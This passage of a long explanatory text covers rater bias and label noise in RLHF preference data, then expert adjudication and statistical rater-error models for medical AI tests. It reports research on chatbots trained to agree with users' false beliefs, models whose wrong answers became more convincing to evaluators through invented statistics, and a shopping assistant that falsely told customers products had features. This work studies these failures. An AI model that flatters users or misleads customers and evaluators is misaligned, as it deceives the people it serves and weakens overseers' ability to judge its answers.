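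Shapira and colleagues consider questions whose wording implies a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one can raise one group's scores above the other's, so they look at how raters judge these mixed pairs. Their measure of rater bias, *B*, is the average over all mixed pairs of the log-odds that raters pick the agreeing answer. The log-odds for a pair is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the chance that raters pick the agreeing answer and the chance that they pick the correction. An even split gives 0, and a 62% preference for agreement gives about 0.5.

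Their theorem is that, if the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters and the comparisons are unlimited, agreeing answers get a higher average reward than correcting ones exactly when *B* is positive. This follows because, under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds for a pair equal the difference between the two answers' scores, so the average log-odds equal the difference between the two groups' average scores.

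In an average of log-odds, a few comparisons in which raters firmly reject a falsehood can outweigh many in which they mildly prefer one. Suppose raters pick the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine mixed pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the falsehood is obvious. The agreeing answer wins more pairs, but the average is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model slightly favours correction on average.

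Real raters do not fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A second theorem allows for this: agreement still gets the higher average reward if

*B* > ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average gap between the raters' real choice probabilities and the fitted ones on mixed pairs, and all of these probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With a gap of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22. Raters who picked the agreeing answer in 56% of every kind of mixed pair would exceed it.

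Raters may prefer answers that agree with the user because supportive answers feel kinder, even when the raters know they are wrong. They may also share the user's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that this preference is strongest when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers, since that person already holds the belief. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that working conditions, such as prolonged stress or distressing material, could also push many raters' choices the same way. The paper has no data on this yet and proposes an audit to look for it. Averaging over raters would not remove such a shared error.

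### How optimisation amplifies a small bias

RLHF pushes the chatbot towards answers with high rewards and penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. A number β sets how hard it pushes. In the ideal case, the trained chatbot gives each answer with probability

π_after(*y*) = π_before(*y*) · e^(β*r*(*y*)) / *Z*

where *Z* is the average of e^(β*r*) over the original chatbot's answers and makes the probabilities sum to one. Let *g* be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for any other answer. The rate of agreement after training is the average of *g* · e^(β*r*) over the original answers, divided by *Z*. Subtracting the original rate leaves

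rate after − rate before = Cov(*g*, e^(β*r*)) / *Z*

where Cov is the covariance over the original chatbot's answers. It is positive if agreeing answers tend to have higher values of e^(β*r*) than the others. Training therefore increases sycophancy exactly when agreement goes together with high reward in this sense.

Suppose the original chatbot agrees with a false belief in 20% of its answers and, as in the earlier example, the reward for each of those answers is half a point higher than the reward for a correction. If the answers got the rewards they deserved, the correction would lead by one point.

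| β | Agreement, with the learned reward | Agreement, with the deserved reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 29% | 8% |
| 4 | 65% | less than 1% |
| 10 | 97% | less than 0.01% |

Raters who split 62 to 38 have produced a chatbot that endorses the false belief almost every time.

In a real chatbot, the scores vary within each group of answers. Only the two groups' average scores matter under weak optimisation, but under strong optimisation e^(β*r*) gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few agreeing answers with very high scores can increase sycophancy even if corrections score higher on average. The effect is small if the original chatbot nearly always gives the same kind of answer, because training has little to shift. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar result for best-of-*N* selection, in which the chatbot writes *N* answers and the user sees only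 the one that the reward model scores highest.

One study tested how often publicly available reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. It took factual questions with known answers and added a hint of a mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, the reward models scored 64 generated answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. A developer who looked only at the overall tendency would see that the models favoured correction, but would miss the large minority of questions on which optimisation favours endorsing the mistake.

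Best-of-*N* selection then had the predicted effect. As *N* grew, the chatbot agreed with the mistake more often on the questions where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on the others. This is a modest confirmation, since selecting by a reward should produce more of what it favours. But the result was not guaranteed, because the researchers had measured what the reward favoured on answers from a different model. A chatbot was also more sycophantic after full RLHF than before it.

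The paper shows that the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy is a penalty on answers that agree with a false belief. In the example, the penalty would be half a point. It would return the chatbot to its original 20%, but no lower, because it cancels the false answer's learned lead without restoring the point that the true answer deserved. The developer would also need a reliable way to detect agreement and a list of questions on which the user is wrong, neither of which the raters' choices provide.

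### Swapped choices and flipped labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether raters would notice if a recorded choice were the wrong one. The method came from psychology, where researchers asked people to choose between two photographs of faces, handed them the one they had rejected, and listened to them explain why they liked it. People missed 87% of those swaps.

Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. After some of the choices, a page showed the chosen answer and asked for a reason. Four times per person, the page instead showed the rejected answer, labeled as the person's choice. Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people missed all four. One participant compared two explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and chose the one that referred to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer,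 which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

The experiment shows that asking raters to explain their choices is a poor way to catch false labels, but it does not show that 91% of preference labels are wrong. The swaps came after the choice, so the original choice may have been sound, and in about a third of the swapped trials the written reason fitted the answer the person had actually picked. Standard rating work also does not ask for reasons, and it may keep both answers in view. More direct evidence about label quality is that participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on 56% of pairs, when coin tosses would have agreed on 50%.

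Language models used in place of the raters have reliability problems of their own. Wu told 15 models, in a calm tone, that they had picked the answer they had rejected. Nine of them nearly always objected, and the other six accepted the false statement between 4% and 33% of the time. But when Wu correctly named a model's choice and then urged it to reconsider, the median model changed its choice in 91% of cases.

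Wu then corrupted labels on purpose. From a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons, the study trained reward models after flipping a random share of the labels, and tested them on 8,552 comparisons whose labels it left alone. For the smaller of two architectures, pairwise accuracy changed as follows:

| Share of training labels flipped | Fall in pairwise accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
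| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

Wu takes the small falls in pairwise accuracy as a sign that the measure fails to detect damage. A more charitable reading for the lower rates of label flipping is that random errors largely cancel out, so a reward model with enough data should still rank most pairs correctly. But the picked answer's lead in reward over the rejected one shrinks, because the flips pull every choice probability towards one half. The average lead halved when about 16% of labels were flipped in the smaller architecture, and at about 33% in the larger. Since RLHF depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order, some of the damage can reach the chatbot without showing in the accuracy figure.

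Label errors did more harm when they were concentrated in close pairs. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the closest answers, the smaller reward model changed its verdict on 40% of the test pairs, almost as many as when Wu flipped half of all labels at random. Flipping the 30% with the clearest difference changed its verdict on 23%. A rater's mood or the page layout is also most likely to decide the choice when the answers are close.

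In a final experiment, a chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. When half of the training labels were flipped, the selected answers were no better than random ones by this measure, yet the corrupted model's own scores rose steadily as it had more answers to choose from. They were bound to rise, since the highest of 64 numbers is nearly always higher than the highest of two, even if the numbers are meaningless. A rise in a chatbot's reward during training is therefore very little evidence that its answers have improved. The reward model used for checking was also trained on raters' choices, so it could detect departures from those choices but not mistakes in them.

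Pairwise accuracy would have revealed the worst case, because it fell to chance when 50% of the training labels were flipped. But Wu left the test labels unchanged, and a developer with biased raters has no test set free of that bias.

### Persuasive wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) describe *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as the first systematic study of whether ordinary RLHF makes chatbots better at misleading real people. They distinguish three kinds of reward: correctness, human approval (whether a person with limited time judges the answer correct), and the training reward, which is a cheap automatic substitute for human approval. Developers want correctness, usually measure approval, and train on the substitute.

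The study used two tasks with answer keys. In the first, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the second, the model wrote a program to solve a problem, and a set of tests determined whether the program was correct. The key for the reading task came from three to five people who had read the passage without a time limit, so it was also a human judgement, but one made under much better conditions than the ratings.

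For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models. One was trained on evaluations of arguments about similar passages, and the other on the general preferences of visitors to a public chatbot comparison site. For the programming task, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. A pilot study had found that human evaluators mostly wrote a few simple tests. This substitute correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

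The evaluators were 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes per question, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes per program and could run it. They earned more for correct verdicts, and did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. In all three settings correctness hardly improved, while the other measures moved a good deal:

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
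|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

With two possible verdicts, an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The researchers counted approved wrong answers only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty cannot explain the increase. The evaluators did not try less hard either. The readers used their full three minutes for both models, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the later model and wrote slightly more tests.

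The evaluators' comments suggest how it happened. Before RLHF, the reading model's arguments sometimes switched from one answer to the other, which helped evaluators spot its errors. After RLHF, its arguments were consistent and cited invented statistics or quotations that looked authoritative. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One such program passed 27% of the full set of tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58%, but evaluators more easily recognised it as wrong.

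As a control, the researchers trained models directly on correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the cause was the flawed reward rather than further training in general.

### A failed replication

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to build on this study and found serious problems in its code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* During training on the reading task, the program cut each story to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its average length. GPT-4o compared the full and shortened stories and judged that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered. The reward model received only the question, the two options and the argument, without the story. The chatbot therefore seldom had the information it needed to answer correctly,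 and the reward model, unable to check its answers, could reward little besides plausibility. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, restoring the full stories and using a newer language model that could reason in writing before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training instead of staying near 50%. When they went back to the shortened stories, accuracy hardly rose above chance, so most of the improvement came from giving both models the full text.

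The original researchers defended their set-up in a reply printed in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that many companies also truncate long texts because they cannot afford to train on them. They said they had hidden the story from the reward model to imitate raters, who have no time to check a long document. Some raters do work this way, but their published paper presented the set-up as standard practice and mentioned neither restriction.

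The critique removes most of the support for the claim that ordinary RLHF has this effect on reading questions. It does not change the finding that people approved many more wrong answers after the training used in the study, whether or not that training counts as ordinary RLHF. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human part of the study. Their corrected model was still wrong on 28% of questions, and nobody has measured whether those wrong answers had become more convincing. They also largely did not re-examine the programming experiment. About 30% of its problem descriptions were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect there.

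Together, the two studies suggest that the outcome depends on how well the reward model distinguishes correct answers from incorrect ones. If it can do this, the easiest way for the chatbot to score well is to be correct, but if it cannot, the chatbot can raise its score only by seeming correct.

### A shopping assistant that had the facts

The chatbot in the disputed reading task mostly lacked the information to answer correctly, but *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested an assistant that had it. In a simulated shop, a customer asks for a product with a certain feature and can see only the prices. The assistant has the product details, which show that the cheapest item has the feature, show that it doesn't, or leave this unclear.

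The study compared a small language model before and after RLHF aimed at the customer's immediate satisfaction. When the details did not settle whether the item had the feature, the share of replies claiming that it did rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. When the details stated that the feature was missing, the share rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

They also estimated what the model represented internally from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question about the feature. These probabilities changed less than its claims to customers did, so the model had mostly kept the information. This resembles the vault problem, in which the system also has the correct answer. Customers gave the reward before they could discover the truth, which created an unusually strong incentive to mislead them, and another language model classified the claims. Still, the main objection to the reading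 task does not apply here, because the assistant could have given the right answer.

### Approval as evidence after training for approval

Suppose one in twenty of a chatbot's answers to a hard question is right, and raters approve every right answer and one in ten of the wrong ones. An approved answer then has a 34% chance of being right, up from 5% before rating. By Bayes' rule, approval multiplies the odds that an answer is right by ten, because raters are ten times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one.

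Now the developer trains the chatbot until it gives only answers that raters approve, keeping those answers in the same proportions as before. Approval rises from 14.5% to 100%, and the share of right answers rises from 5% to 34%. The chatbot has improved, but raters now approve its wrong answers as reliably as its right ones, so their approval no longer changes the odds that an answer is right. A developer who knew that 34% of the answers were right but still multiplied the odds by ten would wrongly conclude that an approved answer had an 84% chance of being right.

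The raters have not changed in this example. Before training, the chatbot's wrong answers had not been selected for their ability to win approval, and raters rejected most of them. Training for approval removes the wrong answers that raters can recognise, leaving the ones they miss. New raters with the same habits and the same few minutes will approve those too. Pairwise accuracy reveals little of this problem if the developer measured it on the original chatbot's answers, which contained fewer convincing mistakes.

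Raters' approval is stronger evidence about a chatbot that was never trained on it, or on anything derived from it. For a chatbot that was, the developer needs a check that was not used as a reward in training, such as a program's full set of tests or a reader with time to go through the whole passage. Developers often read a few answers themselves, which usually exposes a chatbot that has learned a crude trick for raising its score. Wen and colleagues warn that this may fail when the chatbot has learned to persuade people, because it may persuade the developers too.

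## Adjudication panels and statistical models of rater error

A developer who does not trust one expert's labels can ask several experts about each case and combine their answers. This is one of the cheaper ways to improve a reference standard because it needs no new tests on the patient. How much it helps depends on whether the experts make the same mistakes and whether the model's answers have influenced the labels.

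### Majority vote, a senior expert and discussion

Developers settle disagreements between experts in three main ways. In a majority vote, three or more experts label each case independently and the most common answer stands. Alternatively, two experts label each case independently and a third, usually more senior, decides the cases where they differ. Experts can also label independently and then discuss the disputed cases until they agree. The term "adjudication" refers to either of the last two methods.

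In the invented set of 1,000 scans, 50 of the 200 diseased patients have the atypical form that experts mistake for healthy tissue. Each expert also departs at random from the label experts usually give on 5% of scans. A majority vote of three experts departs from that label only if at least two of them do so on the same scan, which happens with probability 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³, or about 0.7%.

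| Reference standard | Copying model's agreement | Truth-tracking model's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 95.0% | 90.5% |
| Majority of three | 99.3% | 94.3% |
| Majority of a very large panel | 100% | 95.0% |

The vote removes most of the random errors from the labels, so the copying model's score rises by more than four points, although the model has not changed and still misses a quarter of the diseased patients.

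*Automated Left Ventricular Dimension Assessment Using Artificial Intelligence* (Howard, Stowell and colleagues, 2021) tested a network that measures the heart's main pumping chamber on ultrasound images. In the first test, its measurements typically differed from single experts' labels by 4.5 mm. On a fresh set of images, they typically differed from the median of 13 experts by 3.5 mm, while single experts differed from that median by 4.4 mm. But nine of the 13 experts had also labelled the training images, so, as in the similar study of dogs' hearts, the comparison would not have revealed a mistake they all made.

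For a yes-or-no question, calling in a third expert to break ties gives the same result as a majority of three, because a third vote cannot change the outcome when the first two agree. A better third expert therefore helps only when the first two disagree. Even if a senior third expert recognises atypical disease every time, that expert sees fewer than five of the 50 atypical scans, because the first two disagree about such a scan only if exactly one of them slips.

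Discussion gives a lone dissenter a chance to persuade the others. At best, the panel would correctly label every atypical scan that at least one expert flagged. At least one of three experts flags an atypical scan 14% of the time, so even then the panel would label about seven of the 50 correctly.

The example is pessimistic because its experts recognise atypical disease only by accident. If each expert had a 30% chance of recognising it, a majority vote of three experts would get 22% of these scans right, and an ideal discussion among them would get 66% right. Discussion is therefore most useful for mistakes that most experts make but some do not.

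### Retinal grades before and after discussion

Many of the mistakes in grading diabetic retinopathy are of this kind. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded 1,813 photographs independently, then reviewed together every photograph on which they had disagreed. After discussion, they raised the majority's grade on 97 photographs and lowered it on 16.

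If the final grades are correct, individual specialists had detected 74–82% of the photographs with moderate or worse disease, and their majority vote had detected 88.1%. The specialists identified the other 25 photographs (11.9%) only during discussion. The majority had graded 22 of those as showing no retinopathy.

The researchers also compared the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists with the specialists' final grades to find out what graders overlook. The two differed on 193 photographs, and a specialist assigned each difference a likely cause. The most common cause, at 36%, was a missed microaneurysm, a tiny bulge in the wall of a small blood vessel. Another 20% involved artifacts, such as marks left by dust on the lens, and in most of these the ophthalmologists had mistaken an artifact for disease. In 16%, the graders disagreed about whether a spot was a microaneurysm or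 a small bleed. The same dust can mark many photographs, so if graders label it as disease, a model trained on their labels could learn to do the same.

Krause and colleagues did not adjudicate their training set, which had more than 1.6 million photographs. They used 3,737 adjudicated photographs to choose settings such as the resolution of the images the model receives. They then measured how well three versions detected moderate or worse disease:

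| Model | AUC against majority grades | AUC against adjudicated grades |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier model | 0.952 | 0.942 |
| Earlier model with higher-resolution images | 0.978 | 0.960 |
| Final model | 0.986 | 0.986 |

The majority grades flattered both versions of the earlier model and made the progress since then look smaller.

The choice of labels also affected how useful higher image resolution appeared. When the task was to detect any retinopathy, including mild cases, higher resolution raised the AUC from 0.952 to 0.984 against the adjudicated grades, but improved it by only about 1% against the majority grades. A microaneurysm may fill one pixel or less of the smaller images and about seven of the larger ones. A developer with only the majority grades would have seen little reason to use larger images, probably because the majority had overlooked many of the lesions that larger images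 reveal.

The specialists never discussed photographs on which they agreed from the start, so any unanimous mistakes remained. They also used yellowish deposits in a flat photograph to judge whether the retina was swollen, although a proper diagnosis usually needs a scan that shows depth. The specialists found that the written definitions did not settle some cases, such as whether an eye with numerous bleeds was moderate or severe, and they agreed on finer rules as they went. Some grades therefore changed because the panel had defined them more precisely, not because it had found a mistake.

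### Two panels reading the same chest X-rays

If discussion brings experts closer to the truth, two panels that discuss the same cases separately should end up closer to each other. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues tested this in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography* (2021), using 1,100 chest X-rays from five Indian hospitals. Three radiologists from one group and three from another read each X-ray. Each panel then discussed its disagreements anonymously online for two rounds and settled the rest by majority vote.

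The researchers measured agreement between the panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. In the "any reader" column, a finding counts as present if at least one of a panel's three readers reported it.

| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
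| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Airspace opacity (cloudy lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Pneumothorax (air around the lung) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Majority votes agreed better than single readers on every finding, as expected if much of the disagreement is random. Discussion improved agreement a lot for fractures and fluid in the lungs, but little or not at all for the other findings.

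The reasons for disagreement differed by finding. Radiologists disagreed about fractures because some of them had not noticed a subtle break, and they usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out. One reader who notices the break is then enough, which is why the any-reader rule did so well. With fluid in the lungs, they had mostly seen the same thing but disagreed about how much fluid should count as a finding. Discussion can also bring out evidence that others can check. In one case, two radiologists had called a heart normal until the third measured its width against the width of the chest.

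However, the panels still differed after discussion. One reported more positive cases than the other for five of the six findings, by 25 to 66 cases. For nodules, it had begun recording "hedge" where the other panel recorded "absent", and agreement between the panels fell. Both panels discussed one possible pneumothorax and reached opposite conclusions, so at least one was wrong even after discussion.

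All six radiologists can also miss a nodule that hardly shows on an X-ray, and Duggan and colleagues suggest that nodules may need another type of image. In *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, radiologists labelled each case from the X-ray and a CT scan, which the software did not receive.

CT scans give the panel information that does not depend on how radiologists read X-rays. But the radiologists also had to decide whether each abnormality on the CT scan was reasonably identifiable on the X-ray. That decision could still reflect their habits of reading X-rays, because they might rule out as invisible an abnormality that a model could detect.

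### Estimating error rates without knowing the answers

A majority vote treats all experts as equally reliable. In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for estimating how often each rater makes each kind of mistake when nobody knows the right answers. Their method is a form of latent class analysis, which assumes that every case belongs to a hidden class, such as "diseased" or "healthy", and infers the classes from the pattern of answers.

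For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the unknowns are the share of patients with the disease, *p*, and the sensitivity Se and specificity Sp of each rater. The key assumption is that raters err independently given the truth. If one rater misses a diseased patient, that must not make another rater any more likely to miss the same patient. The probability that three raters all answer "diseased" is then

*p*·Se₁·Se₂·Se₃ + (1 − *p*)(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂)(1 − Sp₃)

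and the other combinations of answers have similar formulas. A computer looks for the values that make the recorded answers most probable:

1. It starts by taking the majority vote as the right answer for each case.
2. It compares each rater with those answers to estimate that rater's sensitivity and specificity, and it estimates *p* from the share of cases marked diseased.
3. It uses these estimates and Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each case is diseased.
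4. It repeats steps 2 and 3, now counting each case as partly diseased and partly healthy according to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

The result can differ from the majority vote. Suppose half of the patients are diseased, and estimated accuracy is 95% for rater A and 70% for raters B and C, for diseased and healthy patients alike. A answers "diseased" and the other two answer "healthy". These answers have probability 0.95 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0855 if the patient is diseased and 0.05 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0245 if not. The patient therefore has a 78% chance of being diseased.

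Answers alone can reveal who is accurate because, if errors are independent, an accurate rater agrees with the others more often than a careless one does. Three raters can produce eight combinations of answers, whose frequencies must sum to one, so the data supply seven independent numbers. There are also seven unknowns: *p*, three sensitivities and three specificities. The data are therefore just sufficient to solve for the unknowns, assuming the raters do better than chance, but not to test whether errors are independent as well.

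If raters' errors are not independent, agreement becomes misleading. Suppose that A and B trained together and always give the same answer, which is right 80% of the time, while C works independently and is right 90% of the time. If A and B erred independently, they would sometimes disagree unless neither ever erred. The method therefore estimates that A and B are perfect and that C, the most accurate of the three, is right only 74% of the time.

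In the 1,000-scan example, the whole panel shares an error, but the experts' random slips are independent of one another. The method therefore sorts the scans into those that experts usually call diseased and those that they usually call healthy, and treats these groups as the truth. Adding one of the two models as a fourth rater gives the following results, if the number of scans is large enough for chance not to matter:

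| Quantity | True value | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients with the disease | 20% | 15% |
| Each expert's sensitivity | 72.5% | 95% |
| Each expert's specificity | 95% | 95% |
| Copying model's sensitivity | 75% | 100% |
| Copying model's specificity | 100% | 100% |
| Truth-tracking model's sensitivity | 100% | 100% |
| Truth-tracking model's specificity | 100% | 94.1% |

The copying model appears to make no errors, while the model that actually makes none appears to raise false alarms. The developer could not detect this mistake from the data, because the estimates exactly reproduce the frequency of every combination of answers, whether the panel has three experts or thirty.

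Statisticians can add terms that allow for shared errors. But although 20% of the patients in this example are diseased and all the experts make the same mistake, a model with 15% diseased and independent errors predicts exactly the same answers. To tell which is right, the developer needs information from outside the panel, such as biopsies from some patients whose scans every expert called healthy.

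### Checking only the disputed cases

Experts' time is expensive, so testers often send a case to adjudication only if the model and the original label disagree, as the Manipal researchers did with Watson for Oncology. Medical statisticians call this discrepant analysis.

This can go wrong even when the adjudication is perfect. Suppose a tester compares the copying model with one expert on the 1,000 scans, orders a biopsy for each of the 50 on which they disagree, and counts the other 950 as correct. The biopsies show that the model was right in almost every dispute, because most disputes come from the expert's random slips. The model scores 99.75%, with an apparent sensitivity of 98.4%. Its true sensitivity is 75%, because 47 or 48 of the atypical scans are among the 950 that nobody checked. Biopsies of 100 patients chosen at random from the agreed cases would have revealed about five of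 these errors.

In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019) tested Krause and colleagues' retinal model against 13 graders from Thailand's national screening programme, using more than 25,000 photographs. When the model and the grader disagreed and at least one of them had reported moderate or worse disease, retina specialists adjudicated the photograph. Where the two agreed, their answer counted as correct.

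By this standard, the model's sensitivity was 96.8% and the graders' was 73.4%. The specialists then reviewed a random 5% of the photographs on which the model and the grader agreed, and confirmed the shared answer 96.2% of the time. When the researchers applied the error rate from this sample to all the agreed photographs, the model's sensitivity fell to 86.2% and the graders' to 61.1%. Agreed photographs greatly outnumbered diseased ones, so a small error rate in the agreed group added many missed cases.

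The estimated share of disease that the model missed rose from about 3% to about 14%. Its lead over the graders hardly changed, so that comparison is more reliable than the sensitivity estimate for either. But the specialists looked at the same photographs, so any damage they also missed is absent from both sets of figures.

*Retrospective batch analysis to evaluate the diagnostic accuracy*, a study of software for detecting blood clots in the lungs, had no such sample in its reference standard. When the software and the radiologist's report agreed, the study counted their shared answer as correct. Two doctors reviewed the disputed cases and could see both the report and the software's answer.

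### Experts who have seen the model's answer

Showing reviewers the model's answer can also make a panel circular, because people tend to follow it. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues asked ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to examine 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later, they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI system marking suspicious areas. Pathology or three years of follow-up had established which women had cancer.

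The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI missed. The readers' median sensitivity for these cancers was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. Their eyes also settled on fewer points per second with the AI (0.44 instead of 0.47), which fits the idea that they searched less carefully where the AI had marked nothing.

The AI's misses are harder to find when the test labels come from readers who have seen its output. A typical unaided reader would have contradicted the AI on 71% of the cancers it missed, but a reader who had seen its output would have contradicted it on only 39%. Each contradiction would have counted as an error by the AI.

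The readers did not always follow the AI. On 14 healthy cases where it raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The study was small, and at least a third of the test cases were chosen because the AI got them wrong. The researchers called it a pilot and advised caution in interpreting it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covered the version published in *Radiology* in July 2026. In a different eye-tracking study with 150 examinations, *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, readers had a higher average AUC with AI support than without. Seeing a model's output can therefore make experts more accurate overall and still make them unsuitable for testing that model.

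AI advice can still mislead experts who form their own opinion first if they can change it afterwards. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong. Radiologists followed it in 36% of cases when they saw it before reading the image, and wrongly revised their initial reading in 34% when they saw it afterwards.

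Seniority also offers limited protection against wrong AI suggestions, which matters when a senior expert has the deciding vote. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* describes a study led by Thomas Dratsch of University Hospital Cologne, in which very experienced radiologists chose the correct category for 82.3% of mammograms when the AI suggested it, but for only 45.5% when the AI suggested a wrong one.

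In a planned test, the developer can keep the model from influencing the experts' labels by recording the labels before the experts see its output and not allowing revisions. This is harder with hospital records. Once doctors use a model in their daily work, its advice influences their diagnoses, so a later test against those diagnoses partly compares the model with itself.

### Scoring by how far experts agree

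A tester can use expert disagreements to sort the cases instead of resolving them. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, recommend reporting a model's score separately for cases on which experts agreed and cases on which they were divided. They assume, for simplicity, that each expert independently picks the majority's answer with probability *p*, so an expert's expected accuracy against the majority label is also *p*. If *p* is 0.9, the expert scores about 90%, compared with 50% for a coin toss. If *p* is 0.6, the expert scores about 60%, which is hard to distinguish from a coin toss in a small test. A test made up mostly of divided cases can therefore make a weak model look as good as an expert.

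They demonstrated this on 500 chest X-rays from the public CheXpert dataset. Five radiologists supplied the labels, and three others served as the human comparison. Performance was measured by F1, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that the labels confirm. On enlarged hearts, the three comparison radiologists scored 0.68 and Google's Gemini 3 model scored 0.66. On the X-rays where all five labellers agreed, the comparison radiologists scored 0.70 and the model scored 0.35.

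That widening is less dramatic than it looks, because only about six of the 162 X-rays on which the labellers agreed unanimously showed an enlarged heart. The model's figures correspond to finding four of the six and raising 13 false alarms. With so few positive cases, a few false alarms are enough to lower an F1 score sharply. The gap in plain accuracy rose only from 0.06 overall to 0.07 on the unanimous X-rays.

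The results for medical devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are better evidence. All five labellers agreed on 345 X-rays, and nearly half of those showed a device. The radiologists were right on 98% of them and Gemini 3 on 72%. On the 50 X-rays where the labellers split three to two, Gemini 3's F1 was slightly higher than the radiologists'.

Elangovan and colleagues also analysed about 200,000 mammograms from German screening, but had no separate doctors to use as a comparison. Instead, they took one of the labels that had determined the right answer and scored it as if it came from another doctor. Where the labelling doctors agreed, this imaginary doctor automatically scored a perfect 1.00. Incorporation bias inflates the gap of 0.89 between that score and the AI's.

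Unanimous cases are also unrepresentative. Of the roughly 151 X-rays that a majority labelled as showing an enlarged heart, only those six were unanimous. *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists* (Grzybowski, Brona and colleagues, 2022) reports the same imbalance among 335 patients whom three Polish specialists graded for diabetic retinopathy. Of the 36 patients whose final grade was worse than mild, only two had received the same grade from all three specialists. They agreed more often, on 309 of the 335 patients, about the simpler question of whether the disease was worse than mild. But a score based only on patients with identical grades would have left out nearly everyone who needed a referral.

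Sorting scans by expert agreement cannot separate correct labels from shared errors. Of the 1,000 scans, three experts would agree unanimously on about 857, but 43 of those would be atypical scans that all three called healthy, so one unanimous label in 20 would be wrong. The copying model would match almost all of the unanimous labels and the truth-tracking model 95%, so the wrong model would still score higher on the scans that are supposed to give the most reliable comparison.

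De-Arteaga and colleagues' method for a child-abuse hotline faces this problem in training, because it learns from call workers' decisions where the workers are consistent. The records usually contain only one worker's decision on each report, so the researchers have to infer consistency. They train a model to predict the decisions, then estimate how much each worker's past decisions influenced each prediction. If the model is confident in a prediction and that confidence doesn't depend on just one or two workers, they infer that workers in general would decide that kind of case the same way.

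The researchers suggest comparing how the method treats demographic groups as a partial check for the shared biases they warn about, though they do not consider the result conclusive. The comparison could reveal that workers are harsher towards one group of families than another, but it would miss a sign of danger that workers overlook equally in every group.

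## Validation against outcomes

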